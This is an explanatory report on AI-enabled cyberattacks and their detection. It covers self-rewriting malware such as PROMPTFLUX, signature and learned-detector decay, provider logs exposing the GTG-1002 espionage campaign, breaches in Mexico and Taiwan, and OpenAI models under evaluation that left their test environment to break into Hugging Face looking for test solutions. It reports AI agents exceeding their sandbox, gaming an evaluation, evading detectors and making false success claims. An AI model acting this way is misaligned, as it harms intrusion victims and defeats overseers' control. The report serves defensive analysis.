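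In early June 2025, Google identified PROMPTFLUX, a script that installs a decoy program, saves itself among the programs that Windows starts at login, and tries to copy itself to removable drives and network shares. Its novelty was a component that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the script so that antivirus software will not recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the developer had switched off the function that updated the script and had limited the number of requests to Gemini, and the samples showed no ability to break into a computer or network. Google judged that nobody had yet used PROMPTFLUX in an attack.

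PROMPTFLUX requested the latest stable release of a small Gemini model, so it would have benefited from each update. In principle, a capability jump could reach malware already on victims' computers this way, without any work by its author. PROMPTFLUX's dependence on Gemini also let Google stop it without anyone writing a detection. Google disabled the accounts and projects behind it and trained Gemini to refuse such requests. The public learned of PROMPTFLUX on 5 November, five months after Google did.

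### What followed in 2026

Google's November report listed five malware families with new AI features. Google had seen three of them in real operations: PROMPTSTEAL; FRUITSHELL, a remote-control script; and QUIETVAULT, which steals access tokens. The other two, PROMPTFLUX and the ransomware PROMPTLOCK, were experimental. Unit 42 had earlier examined even cruder samples. One request to GPT-3.5-Turbo was for an evasion technique, but the program never used the answer. Another had the model choose a delay of between one and five seconds.

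The next instalment, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), describes attackers using AI in the last quarter of 2025 to become more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. These gains are less dramatic than malware that rewrites itself.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI-related malware reaches victims. The team gathered 405 samples in which AI was part of the program, its delivery or merely its branding. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and all 12 triggered alerts. Most of the others were demonstrations, files companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware labelled with an AI product's name. Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes".

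That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they end before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG, a program that gets its commands from a model while running. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the five families on those computers as querying a model while running. It also searched for exact file hashes, which would miss every new copy of a program that rewrites itself, so the 12 are a minimum. Unit 42's parent company sells the products that raised the alerts. The study is good evidence that AI-written malware of early 2025 set off ordinary detections, but it can't show how self-rewriting malware fared in 2026.

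### Why some detections last longer

A hash function turns a file into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 binary digits, and changing one byte of the file flips about half of them. A search for the old hash then misses the altered file, even if the change has no effect on what the program does.

The developer of the FunkSec ransomware compiled seven variants between 1 and 6 January 2025, by Unit 42's count, and each needs its own hash signature. Unit 42 takes the pace as a sign that a language model helped. That is plausible, but a programmer can also produce a build a day without that help.

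A pattern over several features lasts longer. Suppose a signature lists n features, such as strings of text, and matches any file that contains at least k of them. If a rewrite removes each feature with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the signature still matches is

Σ C(n, i) · (1 − q)^i · q^(n−i), summed over i from k to n.

A signature can list eight features and match any file that contains at least three of them. If a rewrite removes each feature independently with a probability of 50%, this signature still matches 86% of new copies, while one that requires all eight features matches 0.4%. If the probability of removal is 90%, the three-feature signature matches only 4%.

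Language models raise q because they can change names, text and structure throughout a program at once. They can't raise it to 100% for every part of the program, because the program must keep working. PROMPTFLUX instructed Gemini to preserve the decoy, the access key and the rewriting instructions in every version. If these parts stay readable, a signature based on them could match every generation of the script, though Google reports no test of such a signature.

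A behavioural rule lasts longest because it does not depend on the file. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a guide to detecting LAMEHUG, recommends flagging runs of ordinary Windows commands that list a computer's details, processes and services, together with bulk copying of files into the folder the malware used. The model can word the commands differently each time, but the malware still has to list the same things and copy the same documents. The folder name is the weak part of this advice because an attacker can change it with one edit. Without the folder name, the rule would also match some administrators' routine work and run into Axelsson's problem of false alarms.

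### Which costs AI lowers

In 2013 the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators in a "pyramid of pain" by how hard each one is for an attacker to replace once defenders start looking for it. The first three columns below give Bianco's levels and labels, with examples from LAMEHUG. The last column is a judgement based on the cases in this section.

| Level | Example | Trouble for the attacker | Does AI reduce it? |
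|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The hash of one LAMEHUG file | Trivial | There was almost nothing to reduce |
| Internet address | The server that received the documents | Easy | Hardly |
| Domain name | The name of that server | Simple | Hardly |
| Traces on a computer or network | The folder that held the copied documents | Annoying | Yes |
| Tool | The LAMEHUG program | Challenging | Yes, probably the most |
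| Behaviour | Listing the computer's details, then gathering and sending documents | Tough | Partly |

AI makes little difference to how attackers get IP addresses and domain names, because they still have to rent, register or steal them. LAMEHUG's operators used compromised legitimate sites, which are also more disruptive for defenders to block.

The largest change is in tools. Writing a new one used to take skill and time, so many groups shared or reused existing ones. Google describes an Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, that moved from public tools to its own malware and control server while using Gemini for research. Good signatures for the public tools lose most of their value against that group. However, the attackers also gave Gemini a script containing their control server's address and encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

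AI also makes it easier for attackers to learn new behaviour. Google saw an actor with suspected links to China use Gemini to work on systems it did not know well, including cloud services and Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of server programs. An attacker can therefore move to places where defenders have few detection rules, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that many techniques have only one public rule. Still, the attacker's goal limits which behaviour it can change. Anyone who wants a company's documents has to find them, read them and get them out, even if AI writes the code.

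### How quickly learned detectors age

Many security products also use machine-learning models that learn from labelled examples to tell malicious files from harmless ones. Such a detector can recognise a variant that no analyst has described, but it still learns from past attacks. Researchers have measured how its accuracy falls as malware changes, usually with the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of malware that the detector catches:

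F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Around 2018, published scores for Android malware detectors reached 0.99 out of 1, but *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed why nobody should expect that in use. It retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. With the random division into training and test sets that most researchers used, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. Their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32 when they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The random division had let them learn from malware that was closely related to the test samples but, in real use, would not yet have existed.

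Unrealistically high proportions of malware also hid the problem. With 90% malware in both training and testing, the same detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even on later apps, but a program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.95.

Most later studies required training data to be older than test data. *EXE-Bench* (2026) compared 30 Windows detectors trained on files dated 2017 or earlier, using test files from 2019 to 2022. *AsmRAG* (2026) followed detectors for about 18 months from mid-2023, and *Moirae* (2026) tested Android detectors up to five years after their training data ended. The table gives F1 scores.

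| Study | Detector | Period of the later test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | DREBIN, Android | 2015–2016 | 0.91 (random division) | 0.58 |
| *Moirae* | DroidEvolver, Android | 2021 | 0.92 (in 2017) | 0.60 |
| *EXE-Bench* | EMBER, Windows | 2019–2022 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| *EXE-Bench* | MalConv, Windows | 2019–2022 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| *AsmRAG* | EMBER, Windows | June–December 2024 | 0.95 (summer 2023) | 0.91 |

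EMBER uses features that specialists chose, such as details from a file's header, while MalConv learns directly from raw bytes. Both scored 0.99 at first, so testing on files from the training period did not show which would last. The likely reason EMBER lasted longer is that, as with signatures, a program's raw bytes change more readily than the header information Windows needs to run it.

These numbers don't reliably measure how fast detectors decay. The scores of the six best detectors in *EXE-Bench* fluctuated between periods instead of declining steadily. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two Android collections that cover the same years and both follow Pendlebury's rules. DREBIN averaged 0.88 on one and 0.72 on the other. In a separate test with no time gap, DREBIN was trained on apps from Google's store and scored 0.78 on other apps from that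 store but 0.27 on apps from elsewhere. Some of the apparent decay may therefore be due to a change in where the samples came from.

The dates themselves are doubtful. *EXE-Bench* used the compilation time recorded in each file, which malware authors can falsify. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found unreliable timestamps in both harmless and malicious programs. The usual alternative is the day a file first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. But Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any such service. A sample that seems new may therefore be old, and testing a detector on it would understate how much the detector's performance has declined over time.

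### New malware is harder than recent malware

After a capability jump, a detector's age may matter less than whether its training data included similar malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for measuring the two effects separately. It contains 3.2 million files in six formats, collected over 64 weeks from September 2023. The researchers trained a detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 94.48% of the malware, so three months of ordinary change did little to weaken it.

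The team then tested the detector on two harder groups of files. One had 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training data. The other had 6,315 files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first, although at least five did later. The team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test, 0.899 on the new families and 0.572 on the initially undetected files.

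These scores exaggerate the difference because random guessing scores about 0.5 on the ordinary test, where half the files are malicious, but only 0.01 to 0.02 on the harder ones, where malware is rare. The chance that the detector rates a random malicious file above a random harmless one does not depend on how common malware is, and it fell less, from 99.7% to 95.4% for the initially undetected files. An analyst would still experience the lower precision. At the 1% threshold, the detector would flag about 3,030 of the 303,000 harmless test files, so fewer than half its alarms would be real even if it caught every file from the new families.

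The initially undetected files came from all 64 weeks, including the year the detector trained on. They were difficult to detect because they were unusual, and retraining more often would not have solved that. Detection may also be worse than measured, because the collection labels a file harmless if no product flags it after at least 30 days, which would include malware that evaded every product for that long.

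Detectors can miss malware that is unusual but not sophisticated. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) examined malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. One detector's success rate dropped from 87% in 2021 to 39% in 2023, and another's from 77% in 2022 to 27% in 2024–2025, while a third's stayed above 97% throughout. The share of malicious packages that used any evasion also fell over the years, from 37.8% to 22.1%. Between 2022 and 2023 the malware became simpler, and detectors that had learned to look for disguises found fewer of them.

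A language model might stay accurate as malware changes by judging what a program does instead of comparing it with past samples. In *Moirae*, AI agents that had no training on labelled malware kept an accuracy of roughly 87% to 92% on Android apps from 2017 to 2021, while one trained detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. The comparison favours the agents, because their language model almost certainly learned from text written after 2021, which may have included descriptions of the malware in the test. Pendlebury's rule about training on the past applies to language models too. The agents also missed about 23% of the malware from 2021, partly because some programs misbehave only under conditions that the test did not produce.

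### The case for signatures

Signatures are still worth writing, even though each one lasts only until an attacker changes what it matches. A computer can check a file against millions of known hashes almost instantly, and signatures are precise, which keeps false alarms down. An analyst can learn from a match which malware is present and often what to do next. A signature is also just a few lines of text that any organisation can copy.

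Hashes are easy to share but are not always shared promptly. Unit 42's public list of hashes, released in August 2026, includes FunkSec files from January 2025, although other researchers had already described that malware family.

Most importantly, attackers reuse malware. Joyce and colleagues found that 12 of the 6,787 malware families in their main collection accounted for 34% of the malicious files. They had already discarded near-identical files from each week, so exact reuse in the wild is probably greater. Companies told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared. Tests that contain only new samples leave out this older malware, which the old signatures still catch. Even a file that Akamai noticed while hunting for new uses of language models in malware had already matched several YARA rules.

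If signatures filter out familiar attacks automatically, analysts also have fewer alerts to read and are more likely to notice an unfamiliar attack.

### Hunting for prompts and keys

Malware that relies on a commercial language model needs instructions for the model and a way to identify itself to the provider, usually an access key. Alex Delamotte and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, realised that both are fixed text that a signature can match. Their *LABScon25 Replay* describes two searches.

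For the first, they wrote YARA rules for the characteristic structure of each provider's keys and ran them over a year of files on VirusTotal. The rules matched more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains that most of these files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in the code. Such a rule would therefore be nearly useless as an alarm on a company's network, but it worked well for reducing an enormous archive to a list that researchers can work through.

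In the second search, the researchers looked for prompts inside programs and used a language model to judge whether each prompt was malicious. They found MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware of this kind. MalTerminal uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone deployed it, so it may have been a demonstration or a security tester's tool.

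Unlike ordinary signatures, the two searches needed no sample of MalTerminal to find it, because their rules described something that a whole class of programs depends on. Such a rule can exist before a new family's first attack, in which case there is no detection gap for that family. The provider can also revoke a key, which is faster than distributing a detection and disables every copy that uses the key.

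This advantage may not last, because it depends on attackers using commercial services and storing keys and prompts where a scanner can read them. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer needs no commercial key. QUIETVAULT doesn't need one either, because it uses AI tools the victim has already installed, though it still contains a prompt. Legitimate software increasingly contains prompts too, so a rule that looks for them will raise more false alarms each year unless it also takes their purpose into account. A VirusTotal search is also limited to what people have uploaded.

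### Intrusions that leave no malware to match

An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password and uses the administration tools that come with Windows may leave no malicious file. A signature for those tools would match every Windows computer. Hashes, tolerant patterns and learned file detectors all fail here because every file the intruder uses is legitimate.

AI makes this kind of intrusion easier because an agent can work out commands as it goes and has less need to deliver a program that contains them. The agent software may leave recognisable traces, but a file scanner on the victim's computer won't detect them if the agent runs elsewhere.

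The QUIETVAULT malware can enable such intrusions by stealing victims' access tokens for npm and the code-hosting site GitHub and publishing them in a public GitHub repository. A signature might catch QUIETVAULT on the infected computer, but it can't stop someone from using the stolen tokens later, because the service grants access to anyone with a valid token.

The victim then has to rely on behavioural rules and anomaly detection to spot signs such as a login from an unusual place, an account that reads far more than it normally does, or a burst of administration commands at night. Sometimes another organisation has better evidence. When the actor with suspected links to China asked Gemini how to use tokens it held for Amazon's cloud service, Google had a record of the question. The cloud service's records would have shown only that a valid token was being used.

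## The 2025 espionage campaign seen in Anthropic's logs

AI providers record what people ask their models to do, so their logs can contain evidence of attacks on other organisations. In the best-known example, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs, in mid-September 2025. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

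The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. A news summary, *Chinese cyberespionage campaign targeted roughly 30 companies, foreign governments, Anthropic says* (2025), reports up to four, or about one target in eight.

### What the AI did

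The attackers built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework had Claude divide the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and pass them to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security companies testing defences. Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers use, including network scanners and password crackers.

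Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. If the operator's shortest times are paired with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the operator accounts for 3–5% of the total time in these examples.

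These figures exclude the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did this work and that it was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

At its peak the campaign generated thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary and corrected this the next day. A person can't type several requests per second, but ordinary software that uses an AI model can easily send them at that rate, so an alarm based on speed alone would flag many legitimate customers.

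Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What a provider can see

A victim's records cover only what reaches its own computers. The provider's logs also contain the attacker's instructions and the results the attacker's software sends back to the model. The table compares the telemetry a victim would normally have with what the provider could see in a campaign like this one.

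| Step | Victim's telemetry | Provider's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | None | The target's name and the claim that this is a security test |
| Scanning | Connections from an unfamiliar address, among many other scans | The instruction to scan, the results, and similar instructions for other targets |
| Writing an exploit | None until the attacker tries it | Drafts of the code and the results of tests |
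| Using stolen credentials | Logins that may look normal | Where the credentials came from and which ones failed |
| Taking data | Database queries and outbound traffic | Stolen data that the model analyses, and its assessment of the data's value |
| Handing over to colleagues | None | Notes on the systems, credentials and data obtained |

Far more data went into Claude than came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person.

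The exploit-writing row matters most for lead time, because a provider may see a new exploit before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that had Claude search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If a provider can pass such findings to the equipment's makers before an attack, L is positive and the makers can start on a fix. Banning the accounts doesn't achieve this, because the group keeps any exploits it has already saved.

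A provider can observe an attacker only while the attacker is using its model. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions. From then on, only the victims could see what those teams did. Provider logs also contain the model's false claims of success, so confirming a breach may require the victim's help.

### Linking accounts into one campaign

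Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's frontier red team, told a US House hearing in December 2025 that GTG-1002 had set off several automated alarms. But the attackers partly evaded detection with an "obfuscation network" that hid their country of origin and effectively split the attack into smaller pieces, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

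A simple calculation shows why splitting works. Suppose each request is r times as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate security tester, and the requests are independent. After n requests,

odds of an attacker = initial odds × rⁿ.

If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is 1.2 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each request (r = 1.2), then 50 such requests from one account raise the chance that it is malicious to about 48%. If the attacker spreads the requests evenly over ten accounts, the chance for each account is only about 1 in 4,000. The provider can recover the stronger signal only by linking the ten accounts. These numbers are invented, and evidence would accumulate more slowly in practice because real requests are not independent.

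Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 doesn't explain how the company linked the accounts. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic linked the campaign to China partly because the operators' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier state-sponsored groups. The usage logs also showed that the operators mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and paused for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes other evidence that can connect separate sessions, such as saved target lists and standing instructions that users repeat almost word for word.

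Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. That fits the calculation, since weak evidence adds up only over many requests, but it also means the attack was well under way by then. L was therefore negative for the first victims, by an unknown number of days because Anthropic hasn't published the date of the first intrusion. Targets that the group had not yet broken into may have had some warning.

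### The missing indicators

Other defenders learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic did, and the public report contained no addresses, file hashes or other indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it offered no "actionable intelligence" and that existing detections already covered the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to intervene. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that organisations had no way to check whether they too had been victims.

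Klein replied that Anthropic had privately shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. That helped those organisations and their customers, but not other organisations.

Public indicators would probably have done little to stop new attacks by November, because attackers change addresses so often. But Murray wanted them for searching old logs, and old addresses are still useful for that. Beaumont also complained that detections for these techniques already existed. If so, that is partly reassuring, because a victim that ran them had no gap as the formula defines it, though it still had to respond before an AI agent finished.

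Anthropic's September 2026 report included indicators for several groups, among them internet addresses, domains and Telegram group identifiers. The report covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some indicators may have been months old when it was published. In July 2026, Microsoft had described a Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, two months before Anthropic explained how the same group used Claude.

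In that Russian case, the attackers' AI agents also checked whether security products detected their malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The provider could see these repeated attempts to evade a particular detection, while a victim would have found only an unfamiliar file.

### A catalogue of what attackers ask for

Anthropic also published a broader study of its logs, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK and found 482 techniques and sub-techniques. The most common request, made by 560 accounts, was for help with malware. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network.

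The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The figures also don't describe all attackers who use Claude, because they exclude those whom Anthropic failed to notice and accounts for which the researchers lacked enough detail.

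GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 was unusual because its software chained the techniques together and let Claude decide what to do next. An alarm that counted techniques would have missed this, and ATT&CK has no entry for it. Anthropic says it is developing detection signals for such behaviour and discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE.

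Moving between computers was the best single marker of a high-risk account. Accounts that did it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, though some of that difference arises because the scoring gives such techniques a high weight. The more useful finding for a victim is that every observation fitted an existing ATT&CK category, so each action could in principle match a behavioural rule, even if nothing in the catalogue described the campaign as a whole.

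### Two breaches that outsiders pieced together

An outside company made the next large case public. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* lists ten government bodies and a financial institution. The attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data.

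Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the breach while trying new ways to watch hackers online. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), it came across public evidence that included long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Gambit announced the breach and $61 million in funding on the same day, 25 February, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

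Anthropic's logs must have contained the same conversations. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic "investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. This order suggests that Anthropic had not recognised the whole campaign before Gambit pointed it out, although it may have acted against some of the accounts earlier. Rewording a request after the model's warning seems like a useful signal of misuse, but honest security testers do this too.

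Trend Micro, a security company that was tracking the attacker under a name of its own, dates six of the compromises to between 27 December and 4 January. The public announcement came 60 days after the first of these. Gambit held back its full report until 10 April, 104 days after the first compromise, to give the victims more time to respond. Trend Micro used the indicators of compromise in a later, fuller account to confirm that it was tracking the same attacker, a kind of check that GTG-1002's possible victims could not make.

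A second case, in Taiwan, became public in August 2026. The attack took place over about four days in early July. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered the attackers' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files, and reconstructed the attack from it. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes up to eight AI agents working at once, in 12 waves. They mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

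None of this needed a new kind of attack. The agents guessed passwords that followed a pattern based on employee numbers, and 84 of the 85 accounts they cracked gave access to internal systems without a further check. The agents were more careful than Claude had been for GTG-1002, repeatedly testing their own findings and discarding seven false ones.

The victim's own telemetry detected the attack, but too late to prevent the theft. Taiwan's digital ministry says its monitoring units detected an "abnormal attack" in July, and its cybersecurity institute issued alerts from 20 July, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The alerts began probably about two weeks after the attack, and more than three weeks before Dream's report of 12 August. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) nevertheless credits Dream with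 discovering the attack.

The ministry and Dream also differ on how autonomous the attack was. The ministry describes a mixture of manual hacking and AI agents, while Dream says the agents chose their next steps themselves. Both descriptions may be accurate, since an archive of the agents' work would show more of what the agents did than of what people did elsewhere.

| Case | Who noticed | Evidence | Timing |
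|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Its own logs | Noticed an unknown time after the start; public about two months later |
| Mexico | Gambit Security | The attacker's AI conversations | Public 60 days after the first dated compromise |
| Taiwan | Government monitors, then Dream | Abnormal activity, then the attackers' files | Alerts after about two weeks; public in August |

### Whether provider logs will remain useful

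*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, lists six sources from which defenders learn how attackers use AI. It rates provider logs as the clearest and most detailed of the six but predicts that they will become less informative.

| Source | What defenders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | What a model can do in controlled conditions | Models soon master the tests, and real attacks face live defenders |
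| AI searches for flaws in real systems | How well AI finds and exploits weaknesses | Companies choose which results to publish |
| Open-source hacking tools | The minimum that attackers have | Skilled attackers may have better private tools |
| Underground forums | What criminals buy and discuss | Skilled attackers rarely talk there |
| Investigations after attacks | What happened to a particular victim | AI use is hard to prove, and most attacks stay secret |
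| Provider logs | What attackers asked the model to do | Attackers can use other models, and providers decide what to share |

The essay gives three reasons why attackers might stop using commercial models: open-weight models may become about as cost-effective, safeguards may become too strict, or most attacks may not need the best models. The third already applies to many attacks, since the British officials who reported a rise in autumn 2026 said some attackers were using cheap open models. The best open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones that summer.

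The second reason involves a trade-off, because a provider that blocks more attacks may drive attackers to models that nobody monitors. Blocking is still worthwhile if those models are much weaker, but the benefit shrinks as they catch up.

So far, attackers have been slow to leave monitored models. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes state-linked groups still using Claude months after the GTG-1002 case became public. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a monitored American model at all, and suggested that GTG-1002 may have wanted attention. Convenience may be a simpler explanation than a wish to send Washington a message.

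Some of the attackers who stay now steal other customers' access keys, so their requests appear to come from the keys' owners. One criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. Customers' own usage records may be a better place to look for this misuse, because a key's owner should find it easier to recognise an unexplained rise in requests.

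Attackers also divide their work between models. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong whose contents showed attackers using Claude Code together with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The targets included government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan.

In the earlier calculation, a provider that received 50 requests would put the chance of an attacker at 48%. If two providers each received 25 of those requests, each would put it at only about 1%. Combining their logs would restore the 48% estimate, but only if someone could tell that both sets of requests belonged to the same campaign.

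Investigators may then have to rely more on attackers' mistakes. Gambit, Dream and Hunt.io all worked from material that attackers had left unprotected, but the essay predicts that AI will help attackers become more careful. It recommends better methods for recognising AI in a victim's logs, and decoys designed to attract AI agents.

The latest major case shows that those methods may become urgent. On 4 December 2026, US officials said they suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool called Artex to break into government systems. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) names the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture among the victims. *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes Artex as a tool that can automate attacks on several organisations. If attackers run such a tool on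 a model they host themselves, no provider will have a log of its requests.

### Sharing signals between companies

The Attack Surface AI essay proposes that governments set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modeled on the existing Global Signal Exchange. It would collect and compare signals from AI providers, cloud companies and others that run infrastructure for AI agents. The exchange would serve the public interest, so that companies with commercial interests would no longer be the only ones deciding what others learn.

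AI companies have asked for something similar. Axios reported that at the December 2025 hearing, Graham called for "good and quick and sensitive channels" to the government and ways for companies to share information with one another. Anthropic already has its private agreements and says it passes technical indicators to partners in government and industry. It also supplied data for Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Taiwan responded to the July attack by sharing more intelligence between its agencies. These arrangements help their members, but a signal from one provider reaches another only if the two have an agreement or somebody publishes it.

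How much an exchange could achieve would depend on speed. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker stole a developer's access token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An exchange could hardly have saved that victim. Another attacker used similar techniques against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. If those attacks were evenly spaced, a warning that defenders could act on within 24 hours of the first one would have reached about 22 companies in time. If building a detection had taken 14 days, as in the earlier example, the warning would have reached none of them in time.

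## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI had records of its models' commands and written reasoning, similar to the logs that exposed the espionage campaign of 2025. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI learned of its own part a week after the attack ended.

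### What Hugging Face's records showed

The technical timeline in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers about 17,600 actions by AI agents between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day | Actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Preparation on other companies' servers |
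| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Break-in and spread through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Use of stolen credentials, access to source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying out data, clean-up |

Hugging Face had little chance of seeing the activity on the first two days, because most of it happened elsewhere. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents first extracted internal information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. By 22:43, according to noze's account, one stolen credential had given them administrator access to several internal clusters (groups of servers).

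Hugging Face was already using AI to look for attacks. A language model sorted the alerts from its anomaly detection to separate likely attacks from daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several such signals exposed the intrusion. The detection came late because, according to noze, alerts raised during the attack by several layers of the company's defences, including its log collection software, stayed at too low a priority for anyone to understand the whole attack in time.

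The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which points to Monday. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The attack therefore ended 57 hours and 36 minutes after Hugging Face's own servers could first have raised an alarm. Capita took almost exactly as long to quarantine one computer, but it had a high-priority alert from the start, while Hugging Face's early alerts were low priority.

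Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that alerts had waited over the weekend.

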